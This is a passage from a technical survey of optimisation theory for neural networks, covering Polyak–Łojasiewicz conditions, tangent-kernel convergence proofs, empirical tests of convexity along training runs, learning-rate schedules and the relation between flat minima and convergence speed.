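For networks, Chatterjee obtains μ from the data. The derivative of the output with respect to a first-layer weight is an input coordinate multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the unit that the weight feeds. In the columns of J for these weights, each row therefore consists of copies of the input vector, one for each first-layer unit, scaled by the sensitivities. If the input vectors are linearly independent and the sensitivities are not zero, the rows are linearly independent. The other weights cannot decrease the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, so the proof can ignore them.

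Each sensitivity is a sum of products of later weights and activation slopes, so its terms could still cancel. To prevent this, Chatterjee starts the later hidden weights at positive values and uses strictly increasing activation functions. The first layer and the biases start at zero, and the activation functions are zero at zero, so the network's initial output is zero whatever the other weights are. Increasing the output weights then raises μ without changing the initial loss, and the criterion is always satisfied once they are large enough.

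An example is the product model uv with target 1, where u is the output weight and v is the first-layer weight. At the starting point (u, v) = (a, 0), the loss is ½. Within distance R < a of this point, μ = u² + v² is at least (a − R)². The criterion requires R(a − R) > 1, which is possible for some R exactly when a > 2.

The width and depth can have any fixed values, but linear independence requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. This excludes most modern training sets. CIFAR-10, for instance, has about 16 times as many images as input dimensions. The permitted step size can also shrink as the output weights grow.

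Chatterjee extends the result to random Gaussian starts, but only when all weights after the first layer fall in a particular positive range. For a network with two hidden layers of five units and the usual Gaussian variances, the formula gives this event a probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. That probability is only a lower bound on the chance of success. In small synthetic experiments at this size, ordinary random starts did not reliably reach zero loss in 4,000 steps, while the loss from the positive start fell at a steady linear rate over several orders of magnitude. Random starts did better with ten units per layer but could still be noticeably slower.

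### Locally PL regions

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, apply Weyl's inequality to the kernel Θ = JJᵀ/n instead of the Jacobian. Let λ₀ be its smallest eigenvalue at the start and L_Θ its Lipschitz constant in a region that extends at most a distance r from the start. The PL inequality then holds throughout the region with constant

μ = λ₀ − L_Θ·r,

as long as this is positive. They call such a region a *locally Polyak–Łojasiewicz region*.

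The study covers the first three steps of the ball argument but not the fourth. It takes its region from the same group's earlier work, which showed that gradient descent stays inside it if the step size decays in a prescribed way, but guaranteed only a sublinear rate. The new theorem gives a linear rate for a fixed step size but assumes that the iterates stay in the region. For a ball and small enough steps, Chatterjee's criterion could replace this assumption, but it would require values for r and L_Θ, which Aich and colleagues do not compute.

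Their experiments track the kernel and the distance from the start during training. They trained networks with four hidden layers to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, using 11,982 MNIST images, squared loss and 250 steps of full-batch gradient descent. They computed the kernel on a fixed subset of 100 images. The PL ratio column in the table gives the lowest value of ‖∇f‖²/(2(f − f_end)) between steps 20 and 200, where f_end is the final training loss.

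| Width | Step size | λ₀ | Fall in smallest eigenvalue | Final distance from start | Lowest PL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 3% | 0.153 | 5.1 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.042 | at most 22% | 0.178 | 7.0 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 22% | 0.174 | 6.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.148 | 83% | 1.870 | 4.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.148 | 26% | 0.158 | 14.4 |

At width 1,024, the step size that had worked for narrower networks moved the parameters about ten times as far, and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue lost most of its value. Halving the step size reduced the distance from 1.870 to 0.158, preserved most of the eigenvalue, and lowered the final loss from 0.065 to 0.053. A plausible explanation is that the largest curvature grew with width, as the smallest eigenvalue did, and made the original step too large. Each setting was run only once, and all runs used the same random seed.

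The runs show that the step size can determine whether training stays near its starting point, but they are weak evidence for the formula for μ. At width 512, the loss in excess of its final value fell by about 93% between steps 20 and 200. Aich and colleagues compare the measured ratio of 6.9 with a theoretical constant of about 0.06, which comes from the 100-image kernel. The constant for the full training loss must be far smaller, because adding examples cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, while the divisor increases from 100 to 11,982. λ₀ is therefore at most 0.0007, and with that value the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 0.01% over the same 180 steps.

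The measured ratios are probably also too high. If the kernel stayed positive and the run stayed in the region, the theory implies that the loss would eventually go to zero. The final loss of 0.049 at width 512 would then be the value at which training stopped, not the minimum, and subtracting it would make the denominator too small.

Aich and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on five classes of CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent. The lowest ratios in three runs were between 7 and 12, which shows PL-like behaviour. The network was too large for them to track the kernel's eigenvalues, so the experiment did not test their explanation for this behaviour.

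### Conditions required only along the path

Since the proof of linear convergence needs the PL inequality only at the points visited, Chaudhry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Trajectory-Restricted Optimization Conditions and Geometry-Aware Linear Convergence*, let the constant differ from step to step. If the inequality holds with constant μ_i on a set that contains the i-th iterate, the excess loss after k steps of size 1/L is at most

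(1 − μ₀/L)(1 − μ₁/L)···(1 − μ_{k−1}/L)

times its initial value. A few slow steps then do not spoil the bound for the rest of the run.

For the earlier eight-step run on x² + 3sin²x from x = 3, the bound with the best global constant allows 84% of the initial loss to remain. Multiplying the factors for the points actually visited lowers the bound to 2%, while the loss that actually remains is about 0.01% of the initial loss.

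The product is easy to compute after a run, but using it as a prediction requires knowing in advance where the iterates will go. Like Aich and colleagues, Chaudhry and colleagues assume this is known. Their main applications are problems such as sparse regression, where a penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Earlier work shows that, under suitable conditions, the set of nonzero coefficients stops changing after finitely many steps. From then on, only the conditioning of the problem restricted to those coefficients matters, and it can be much better than that of the full problem.

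### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of *tokens*, such as pieces of words. Their attention layers update each token using a weighted average of the others. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) proves local convergence for an idealised transformer with infinitely many layers and any number of attention heads per layer, including infinitely many. Gradient flow converges linearly to a global minimiser if part of the tangent kernel is positive at the start and the initial loss is small enough.

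As in Chatterjee's proof, it is enough to consider one group of parameters, because the others can only add to the kernel. Here that group is the value matrices, which transform the tokens before averaging. Each input defines a function of a vector q, the logarithm of the average of e^⟨q,y⟩ over the input's distribution of tokens y. Barboni and colleagues show that the attention kernel is positive exactly when no nontrivial linear combination of these functions for different inputs is affine. This holds with probability one for finite sets of tokens drawn independently from a continuous distribution.

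The result does not depend on the number of tokens, unlike some earlier results for a single attention layer or deep transformers with skip connections. The setting still differs from ordinary practice, since the model contains only attention layers, with a fixed key matrix and an additional bias, and the theorem concerns gradient flow rather than the stochastic methods used to train real transformers. The requirement of a small initial loss plays the same role as that of a small initial residual in the ball argument.

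### Does staying near the start rule out learning features?

Neural networks are useful largely because their hidden layers learn *features*, representations of the input that suit the task. If the parameters barely move during training, the hidden layers may stay close to random. Barboni and colleagues explain that this happens in very wide networks whose output weights scale like 1/√k. The tangent kernel is then nearly constant, and training amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's 2019 theorem, the weights start about √(kd) from zero but move only about √n. If kd = n² and n = 50,000, they move about 0.4% of their initial distance from zero, ignoring constants.

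The objection is therefore serious for these proofs as explanations of practical training. But it applies only to how they extend the PL inequality. The identity ‖∇f‖² = rᵀJJᵀr holds at every parameter vector, however far from the start. Even the ball argument does not need a constant kernel, since with α = σ₀/2 the kernel's smallest eigenvalue may fall by three quarters.

In the product model, the PL inequality can hold along a path even when the kernel changes greatly. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. From (10, 0), it ends near (10, 0.1), and the kernel u² + v² changes by only 0.02%. From (0.1, 0), it ends near (1, 1), after moving more than 13 times the initial length of the parameter vector, and the kernel grows from 0.01 to 2. The second start fails Chatterjee's criterion, which requires a > 2 for a start at (a, 0). But u² + v² is never less than u² − v² = 0.01, so the PL inequality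 holds along the whole path with μ = 0.01, and the flow converges to zero loss.

This proof replaces the ball with a conserved quantity. A similar proof for a network that learns features would need a lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue along a long path, or at least on the weighted average of eigenvalues that determines the gradient. In the *mean-field* regime, where the output weights scale like 1/k instead of 1/√k, the parameters can move substantially even in infinitely wide networks. Researchers have proved global convergence in this regime for some shallow networks. Barboni and colleagues also work in this regime, but their theorem assumes a small initial loss, so it does not guarantee convergence when training starts far from a solution.

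## Do real neural networks satisfy these conditions?

Ordinary networks do not satisfy the PL inequality everywhere, and some do not satisfy it even near their best solutions. Researchers have therefore tested whether weaker conditions hold along actual training runs. These conditions often appear to hold, but this is partly because of how they are measured.

### Why PL fails globally

The PL inequality rules out stationary points that are not global minima, and standard networks have such points. Suppose a network with tanh hidden units and squared loss has every weight and bias at zero except the output bias, which equals the average target. The network then predicts the average for every input, and no other constant gives a lower loss. Changing an output weight has no effect because the hidden units output tanh(0) = 0, and changing a hidden weight or bias has no effect because the output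 weights are zero. The gradient is therefore zero, but the loss is above its minimum if the network can do better than a constant. Karimi and colleagues list this failure of PL among the main criticisms of their condition.

Global smoothness fails as well. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that for two-layer linear networks, under mild assumptions, the only constants valid everywhere are μ = 0 and L = ∞. The product model shows why, because u² + v² is zero at the origin and grows without limit away from it. In practice L also changes during training. In *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025), estimates of L for an image network and a small language model vary with the excess loss and can be extremely large at the start of training.

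### A network where PL fails near its minima

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves that PL can fail even close to a solution. In its setting, a fixed "teacher" network produces the targets by adding the outputs of k ReLU units, and a "student" network of the same form, with n units, learns to match it. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, the teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal unit vectors, and the loss is the squared error averaged over the whole input distribution, not over a finite training set.

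When n = k, the loss is strongly convex near every global minimum, with curvature at least ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09 at the minimum. When n > k, both PL and convexity fail in every neighbourhood of every global minimum at which the loss is differentiable.

The simplest case has one teacher unit with weight vector v and two student units with weights ½v each. Move the student's weights to ½v + εu and ½v − εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The two vectors still add up to v, so the student is exactly right on inputs that activate both units or neither. It is wrong only where exactly one unit is active. That happens with probability proportional to ε, and the error there is itself of order ε. For small ε, the calculation gives

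- loss ≈ 0.85ε³,
- squared gradient norm ≈ 3.2ε⁴,
- PL ratio ‖∇f‖²/(2f) ≈ 1.9ε.

The ratio goes to zero at the minimum, so no positive μ works. Gradient flow from such a point reduces ε like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³, which is much slower than exponential decay.

This does not contradict the proofs based on the tangent kernel, which concern finite training sets. With finitely many examples, a small enough ε leaves no example in the region where the student is wrong. If no example lies exactly on the boundary where a unit switches on, the outputs are linear in the student's weights in a neighbourhood of the solution. The training loss is then a least-squares loss in that neighbourhood, so PL holds there. But the neighbourhood generally shrinks as the training set grows, so the theorem is a reason to doubt PL for networks with far more data than units.

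The bad directions are also rare. Safran and colleagues show that, for small perpendicular moves, the curvature towards the minimum is generally positive unless the movements of units that share a teacher vector cancel, as in the example. Under a related assumption, they prove that gradient descent with small random perturbations gets close to the minimum.

Failure of PL near the minima does not make this problem harder to solve. The conditions near a minimiser determine how fast training finishes, but here they are a poor guide to whether gradient descent reaches the minimiser. In earlier experiments by Safran and Shamir, gradient descent often got stuck in local minima when n = k, where the loss is strongly convex around the global minima. With two extra units, it did not get stuck for networks of up to 20 units. The 2020 theorems suggest a reason. Splitting a suitable unit in two turns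 a non-global minimum into a saddle point if the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. Every local minimum found in the experiments met this condition.

### Does the gradient point towards the endpoint?

Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, examined whole training runs. They trained a network, saved its final parameters w_T, and then repeated the run identically. At each step of the repeat, they took the gradient G on the current batch of examples and computed two ratios:

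secant ratio = ⟨G, w − w_T⟩ / ‖w − w_T‖²

gradient ratio = ‖G‖ / ‖w − w_T‖

A lower limit μ on the secant ratio is the restricted secant inequality with w_T in place of the nearest minimiser. An upper limit L on the gradient ratio takes the place of smoothness. They call this an "upper error bound"; its inequality runs in the opposite direction to that of the error bound defined earlier. Dividing the secant ratio by the gradient ratio gives the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to w_T.

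| Model and data | Cosine for most of the run | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 0.0075 to 0.02 | 88.9° to 89.6° |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | above 0.0018 | below 89.9° |
| Transformer, WikiText-2 text | above 0.05 | below 87.1° |

The cosine was never negative on CIFAR-10 or WikiText-2, and was negative only very rarely on ImageNet. But the angles were close to 90 degrees. With the best possible step size, one step multiplies the squared distance to w_T by 1 minus the squared cosine. At a cosine of 0.01, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 46,000 such steps.

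### How much of the alignment is built in?

The endpoint depends on the gradients that the experiment compares with it. In plain SGD, w_T is the current point minus all the remaining steps, including the current one. With a fixed step size η, adding up the changes in squared distance to w_T over the run gives

Σ⟨G_t, w_t − w_T⟩ = ‖w₀ − w_T‖²/(2η) + (η/2)Σ‖G_t‖².

The right-hand side is positive for any sequence of gradients, so the inner product must be positive on average regardless of the loss. Only its behaviour at individual steps is informative about the loss.

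Guille-Escuret and colleagues discuss this bias and compare their runs with a random walk in a very high-dimensional space. The walk's cosine is about 1/√(T − t), where T − t is the number of steps left. With 10,000 steps left, the cosine is about 0.01, which is within the range for CIFAR-10.

They argue that real training differs from a random walk because its cosine stays nearly constant for most of the run, while the random walk's keeps rising. The cosine also changed little with the random seed or with the length of training, from 100 to 280 epochs (passes through the data). Two artificial losses, one convex but noisy and the other nonconvex, gave erratic and sometimes negative cosines. So the steadiness of the cosine probably reflects something about networks, but the size of the cosine is weak evidence.

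The same doubt applies to the constants that Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues report in *Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality* (2022). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 360 epochs, or 18,000 steps, with step size 0.1. The secant ratio never fell below 0.0010, and the gradient ratio never exceeded 2.303. A random walk with the same step size and number of steps would keep its secant ratio above about 0.00056, so a lower limit of this order can occur without a favourable landscape.

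Gradients recorded along a path also give very little information about the loss elsewhere. The 2022 paper proves that if the recorded gradients meet both limits, some function satisfies both conditions everywhere and has exactly those gradients at the recorded points. The convergence theory therefore applies to the recorded run. The function is a quadratic changed only inside tiny balls around those points. But a similar construction could produce a function that has the same gradients at those points and is badly behaved everywhere else. Guille-Escuret and colleagues think the true loss is unlikely to satisfy both conditions everywhere.

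The resulting guarantee is very weak. It uses a step size of μ/L², about 0.0002 here, and multiplies the squared distance by 1 − μ²/L² at each step. Getting ten times closer would take about 22 million steps. Leaving out the first 30 epochs reduces this to about 220,000 steps, still far more than the 18,000 in the actual run. A run with such a small step size would also follow a different path, where the constants might not hold.

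### The α-β condition

Some networks fail the test even when the target is their own endpoint. Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, trained a three-layer LSTM, an older type of language network, on two standard text datasets. Early in training, the downhill direction of the full loss pointed away from the final parameters. The PL constant along the run was about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. Even if L were 1, the PL bound would guarantee a tenfold cut in excess loss only after at least 23 million steps.

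They propose a condition that tolerates such behaviour. Let f_i be the loss on example i, f_i* its minimum, and p(x) the minimiser of the whole training loss nearest to x. The *α-β condition* requires, for every example,

⟨∇f_i(x), x − p(x)⟩ ≥ α(f_i(x) − f_i(p(x))) − β(f_i(x) − f_i*), with α > β > 0.

Without the β term, this would be quasar-convexity for each example. The β term lets an example's gradient point the wrong way, by an amount that grows with how badly the model fits that example. Averaging over the examples shows the effect on the whole loss:

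⟨∇f(x), x − p(x)⟩ ≥ (α − β)(f(x) − f*) − βσ²,

where σ² is f* minus the average of the f_i*. At a stationary point the left-hand side is zero, so the excess loss there can be at most βσ²/(α − β). Saddles and local minima can exist, but only up to this height. If the model interpolates, σ² is zero and every stationary point is a global minimum.

The convergence guarantee is correspondingly weaker than under PL. If each f_i is L-smooth and the step size η is at most (α − β)/(2L), the lowest expected excess loss in K steps of SGD is at most

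dist(x₀, S)²/(ηK(α − β)) + 2ηLσ²/(α − β) + 2βσ²/(α − β).

Taking many small steps shrinks the first two terms at a rate of 1/√K, but the last term does not depend on the step size or the number of steps. It is at least twice the height of the highest stray stationary point, so the theorem never guarantees getting below that point.

In one of the paper's own examples, this makes the guarantee vacuous. The loss is the average of 1 − e^(−x²−y²) and the same function centred on (2, 2). It has a minimum near each centre and a saddle at (1, 1), where the loss is about 0.36 above its minimum. The last term is therefore at least 0.73, but the excess loss is below 0.51 everywhere in the plane.

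The condition is also easy to satisfy if β is unrestricted, so the useful information is in the size of the constants. Suppose that, at every minimiser of the total loss, each example's loss is above its own minimum by at least some fixed margin. Raising α and β together then lowers the right-hand side without limit, so any smooth loss satisfies the condition on a bounded region for large enough α and β. Islamov and colleagues prove the condition this way for a two-layer ReLU network of any width with logistic loss and a penalty on large weights.

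The experiments cover fully connected and convolutional networks, ResNets with 9 to 34 layers, an LSTM, a graph network, a recommendation model, a medical-imaging network and a translation transformer. They also include two Pythia language models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Since the constants are not unique, Islamov and colleagues looked for all pairs with α ≥ β + 0.1 that satisfy the condition at every measured step, and found such pairs in every case. The smallest workable values rose from narrow to medium-width networks and fell again for wide ones. They also tended to fall as depth and batch size increased, and were higher for the large benchmark models, which fit their training data less closely. These tests again use the final iterate in place of p(x), and Islamov and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the condition only along the paths of particular optimisers.

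### Why do learning-rate schedules follow convex theory?

For language models, the most striking evidence comes from *learning-rate schedules*, which set how the step size changes during training. A common schedule keeps the step size constant, then lowers it to zero in a final "cooldown", during which the loss drops suddenly. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bound for SGD on convex functions, smooth or not, reproduces the shape of these loss curves.

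If the step size falls linearly from η to zero over T steps, the bound on the final excess loss is approximately

D²/(ηT) + ηG²,

where D is the initial distance from the solution and G limits the size of the gradients. The best step size is D/(G√T), which gives a bound of 2DG/√T. With a constant step size, the second term gains a factor that grows like the logarithm of T, and a cooldown removes it. The theory also predicts that the popular cosine-shaped schedule needs about twice the initial step size of a schedule with a short cooldown, as experiments had found.

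The predictions were useful in practice. When Schaipp and colleagues extended training from 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000, they used the theory to choose a smaller step size, multiplying the original by 0.525 or 0.375. This lowered the validation loss of models with 124 and 210 million parameters by around 0.01, which would otherwise have taken 6% to 7% more training.

In *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) extended the comparison to GPT-2-type models with up to 7 billion parameters. They fitted the curve L_∞ + Q/√T to final losses, where T is the number of training steps and L_∞ is the limit for very long training. Fits to small runs predicted the losses of runs up to 80 times as long and models up to 70 times as large. Under this formula, halving the gap between the loss and L_∞ takes four times as many steps. SGD with shrinking step sizes has a faster guaranteed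 rate of 1/T under PL, so these curves show no sign of a PL inequality with a useful constant.

The agreement does not show that the losses are convex. Convexity implies the bound, but a nonconvex loss can produce the same curve. For example, a nonconvex PL function with noisy gradients can also show a drop during cooldown, because under PL the noise floor of SGD is proportional to the step size. The bound is also only an upper limit, and it applies to SGD. Most of the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step. Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for the match.

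The fitted constants are also hard to interpret. Bu and colleagues estimate D and G from the loss curves and explicitly stop treating them as a distance and a gradient size. Their formula closely fit published results for the Chinchilla language models, but the fitted limit, which is the predicted loss after unlimited training, was 2.016 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 2.053 for one with 12.6 billion. Taken literally, this means the larger model would end up worse.

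### Direct tests of convexity

The convex proof needs an inequality that researchers can measure. For a convex loss and any reference point w*,

Σ⟨∇f(w_t), w_t − w*⟩ ≥ Σ(f(w_t) − f(w*)).

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) took w* from the end of a previous run and divided the left-hand sum by the right-hand sum. A convex loss gives a ratio of at least 1. A ratio K between 0 and 1 weakens the usual guarantee by a factor of 1/K, and the argument fails if the ratio is negative.

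The ratio stayed above 0.5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for the language model BERT. For GPT-2 it was negative with both optimisers tested, and ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity. Bu and colleagues fitted the loss curves of models like GPT-2 well, so a good fit can occur where the standard convex argument appears to fail. However, the test used only one reference point, and the inequality might hold for another.

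Whether a loss looks convex also depends on how far apart the compared points are. Between consecutive steps, GPT-2's loss did behave like a convex function on average. Similarly, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds only slight negative curvature during training, and convex behaviour between pairs of possible updates from the same point. But it also cites earlier findings that the loss can rise steeply along a straight line from an early point in training to the end.

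Away from the training path, the landscape can look much worse. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) measures the loss of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on a sentiment-classification task. The loss was strongly nonconvex along 100 random directions. Curvature estimates for 8,000 directions included positive and negative values and ranged over eight orders of magnitude. The most extreme values should be treated with caution because the estimates used perturbations of size 10⁻⁴. The standard three-point formula divides by the square of that size, so an error of 0.01 in the loss would appear as a curvature of a million.

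## Does fast convergence conflict with flatness?

Steep growth around the minimisers speeds up gradient descent, while flat minima are thought to do better on new data. Whether fast convergence conflicts with flatness depends on which curvatures change and whether the step size changes with them.

### The tangent kernel determines both

The squared loss ½‖r‖² has gradient Jᵀr, where r is the vector of residuals and J is the Jacobian. Differentiating again gives the Hessian,

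H = JᵀJ + Σ r_i∇²r_i.

At an interpolating minimum every residual is zero, so the Hessian reduces to JᵀJ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel JJᵀ. If JJᵀv = λv with λ > 0, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv), so Jᵀv is an eigenvector of the Hessian with the same eigenvalue. If the loss is an average over n examples, dividing both matrices by n keeps their nonzero eigenvalues equal.

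The kernel's largest eigenvalue is therefore the sharpness of the minimum, and the sum of its eigenvalues is the Hessian trace. If the kernel is positive definite, its smallest eigenvalue determines the local PL constant, because the PL inequality holds near the minimum with any constant below that eigenvalue.

The eigenvalues of the kernel and the Hessian can differ away from interpolation. For the product model, with weights now called a and b and loss ½(ab − 1)², the kernel at the origin is zero, but the Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1. For trained networks, the mismatch is smaller for the largest eigenvalue. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) cites measurements in which JᵀJ accounts for most of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and defines sharpness as the kernel's largest eigenvalue.

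In real networks, the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues are usually far apart. According to *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019), most of the eigenvalues are small compared with the largest few, and training is slow in the directions of the small ones. So lowering the sharpness need not change the small eigenvalues that limit training speed.

### One product: the flattest minimum is the slowest

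In the product model, a² + b² is the PL ratio ‖∇f‖²/(2f) and, at a minimum, also the sharpness. On the hyperbola ab = 1, it is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it is 2. At (4, ¼) it is 16.06.

Under gradient flow, the loss shrinks at a relative rate of 2(a² + b²). Convergence is slowest near the flattest minimum, (1, 1), where a tenfold reduction in the loss takes about 0.58 units of time, compared with 0.07 near (4, ¼).

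Gradient descent has the same ordering if the step size is the same at both minima. With η = 0.05, each step multiplies a small error by 0.9 near (1, 1) and by about 0.2 near (4, ¼). But the flat minimum allows a larger step. With η = ½, a small error near (1, 1) almost disappears in one step, while near (4, ¼) it grows sevenfold. If the step size is 1/(a² + b²) at each minimum, convergence is equally fast at both to first order, because each has only one nonzero curvature and therefore a condition number of 1.

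### Layer imbalance

The difference q = a² − b² measures how unequal the two layers are. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, express the sum of squares through it:

a² + b² = √(q² + 4(ab)²).

At a minimum this becomes √(q² + 4), so a larger imbalance means both a larger local PL constant and a sharper minimum. Because gradient flow conserves q, the starting weights determine how sharp the final minimum is.

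The earlier convergence proof for this model used the bound a² + b² ≥ |q|, which gives no positive lower bound when the imbalance q is zero. Balanced weights can still converge exponentially if their product starts positive. For example, gradient flow from (½, ½) has zero imbalance, but ab starts at ¼ and rises towards 1, so a² + b² is never less than ½. Gradient flow from (½, −½) instead converges to the saddle at the origin.

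*On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) extends the measure to chains of m scalar weights by taking the largest difference between any two squared weights. If the product of the weights is 1 at the minimum and the loss has the factor ½, the sharpness is Σ1/w_i². Its lowest value is m, reached when every weight has absolute value 1, so even the flattest minimum gets sharper as the network gets deeper.

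The relation between flatness and balance is looser for weight matrices. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) proves that, when the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the flattest minima of deep linear networks are only nearly balanced. Low sharpness limits how strongly the layers up to any given depth can amplify a signal, but it does not force all layers to have the same size.

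Ginsburg also shows that a penalty on squared weights makes the imbalance decay exponentially, even under gradient flow. In the two-weight model, this penalty moves the weights towards the flattest minimum, where the unpenalised loss has its lowest PL constant.

### Two products: flattening can help

Adding a second, independent product gives the loss ½(ab − 1)² + ½(cd − 1)². The kernel at a minimum has two eigenvalues, a² + b² and c² + d², and the convergence speed depends on both. The table gives the approximate number of steps needed to reduce a small error tenfold, first with a fixed step size and then with a step size of 1 divided by the sharpness.

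| (a, b) and (c, d) | Smallest curvature | Sharpness | Trace | Condition number | Steps, η = 0.05 | Steps, η = 1/sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (4, ¼) | 2 | 16.06 | 18.06 | 8 | 22 | 18 |
| (4, ¼) and (4, ¼) | 16.06 | 16.06 | 32.13 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Balancing the second product takes the model from the middle row to the top row. The sharpness falls from 16.06 to 2 while the smallest curvature stays at 2. This flattening doesn't affect the speed of convergence at a fixed step size, but with the adjusted step it reduces the number of steps from 18 to 1.

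Balancing only the first product (going from the bottom row to the middle one) instead lowers the smallest curvature, so convergence is slower with either step size. The trace falls by almost half, but the sharpness does not change. Flatness therefore conflicts with speed here if it is measured by the trace, whereas by sharpness the minimum has not become flatter.

Adjusting the step size does not remove every conflict between fast convergence and flatness, because balanced minima do not always have the best condition number. Suppose the target of the second product is 4 instead of 1. At balanced minima, the curvatures are 2 and 8, so the condition number is 4. If both products have an imbalance of 15, the curvatures are about 15.1 and 17, and the condition number is only 1.12. With a step of 1/sharpness, reducing the error tenfold takes about 8 steps at the balanced minimum and about 1 at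 the much sharper, imbalanced minimum.

Even so, fast convergence does not require the sharper minimum. Keeping the second product balanced and unbalancing only the first until a² + b² = 8 gives a condition number of 1 and a sharpness of 8, the lowest sharpness possible for these targets. The only drawback is that the trace rises from 10 to 16.

*A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar dependence in two-layer linear networks. Splitting a linear model's weight matrix into two factors distorts its gradient by an amount that depends on the current weights. Near a minimum, this distortion worsens the convergence rate by at most its condition number. A suitable starting point can bring that number arbitrarily close to 1.

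Flattening slows convergence when it lowers the smallest curvature and the step size stays the same. Lowering only the largest curvature does not slow convergence at a fixed step size, and speeds it up if the step size then increases.

### Where gradient descent ends up

The comparison so far takes the minimum as given, but gradient descent also influences which minimum it reaches. In *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, Beneventano and Woodworth (2025) analyse the product model with vectors a and b. This model is a linear network with one input, one output and any number of hidden units.

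They prove that gradient descent converges linearly to a global minimum if the initial imbalance is nonzero and the step size is below two limits. The first limit depends on the initial residual, and the second is 2 divided by an upper bound on the sharpness of the final minimum. The PL inequality fails at the origin, but the proof shows that the weights stay far enough from it for the inequality to hold along the path.

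Gradient descent also ends at a flatter minimum than gradient flow. With a single hidden unit and residual r = ab − 1, one step changes the imbalance to

q_next = (1 − η²r²)q.

Gradient flow follows a curve on which q is constant. A discrete step moves along the tangent to that curve, which brings the weights slightly closer to balance. As long as η|r| is below 1, each step reduces the imbalance without eliminating it.

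The table shows how large the effect is when gradient descent starts from (4, 0). It gives the number of steps until the residual stays below 0.001 and the sharpness of the final minimum.

| Step size | Steps | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | – | 16.12 |
| 0.001 | about 430 | 16.12 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 16.06 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 15.88 |
| 0.123 | 39 | 14.79 |

With a step size of 1/16, gradient descent happens to land exactly on (4, ¼). Larger steps overshoot, and the weights bounce from one side of the hyperbola to the other. Convergence takes longer, but each bounce reduces the imbalance. The theorem's upper limit on the step size is about 0.124 here.

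Beneventano and Woodworth describe a trade-off between speed and flatness. The logarithm of the imbalance falls by roughly η² times the sum of all squared residuals, so fast convergence leaves little time for flattening. Less imbalance can also reduce a² + b² along the path, which slows convergence. But slow training alone does not cause flattening. The run with η = 0.001 takes the most steps and flattens least, because the effect of each step is proportional to η². In the table, the trade-off appears only for step sizes above 1/16, where overshooting slows convergence.

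Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) generalise the flattening result to chains of any depth in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*. At each step of gradient descent, they consider the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from that point. They prove that this value never increases for a large set of starting points and step sizes. In experiments, it also fell steadily for several practical architectures, including a ResNet-20.

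At ordinary step sizes, gradient descent may end with nearly the same sharpness as gradient flow. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) finds that this holds below a critical learning rate, even though the two paths can differ noticeably.

### Trading speed for flatness on purpose

In *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima*, Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026) give up linear convergence to reach flatter minima. They multiply the Polyak step size, which is f/‖∇f‖² for a loss f with minimum zero, by 4. In a quadratic valley with a single nonzero curvature, the result equals 2 divided by the curvature, so without damping each step would land on the mirror-image point on the other side. They add a damping factor, which approaches 1 as the loss approaches zero, to make the jumps gradually smaller.

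While the parameters jump across the valley, they also drift along its floor towards lower sharpness. The drift per step is proportional to the squared distance from the floor. Under linear convergence, the sum of these squared distances is finite, so the total drift is limited. With the damped steps, the distance after k steps shrinks only like 1/√k. The squared distances add up like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so the drift can continue. However, the loss falls only like 1/k.

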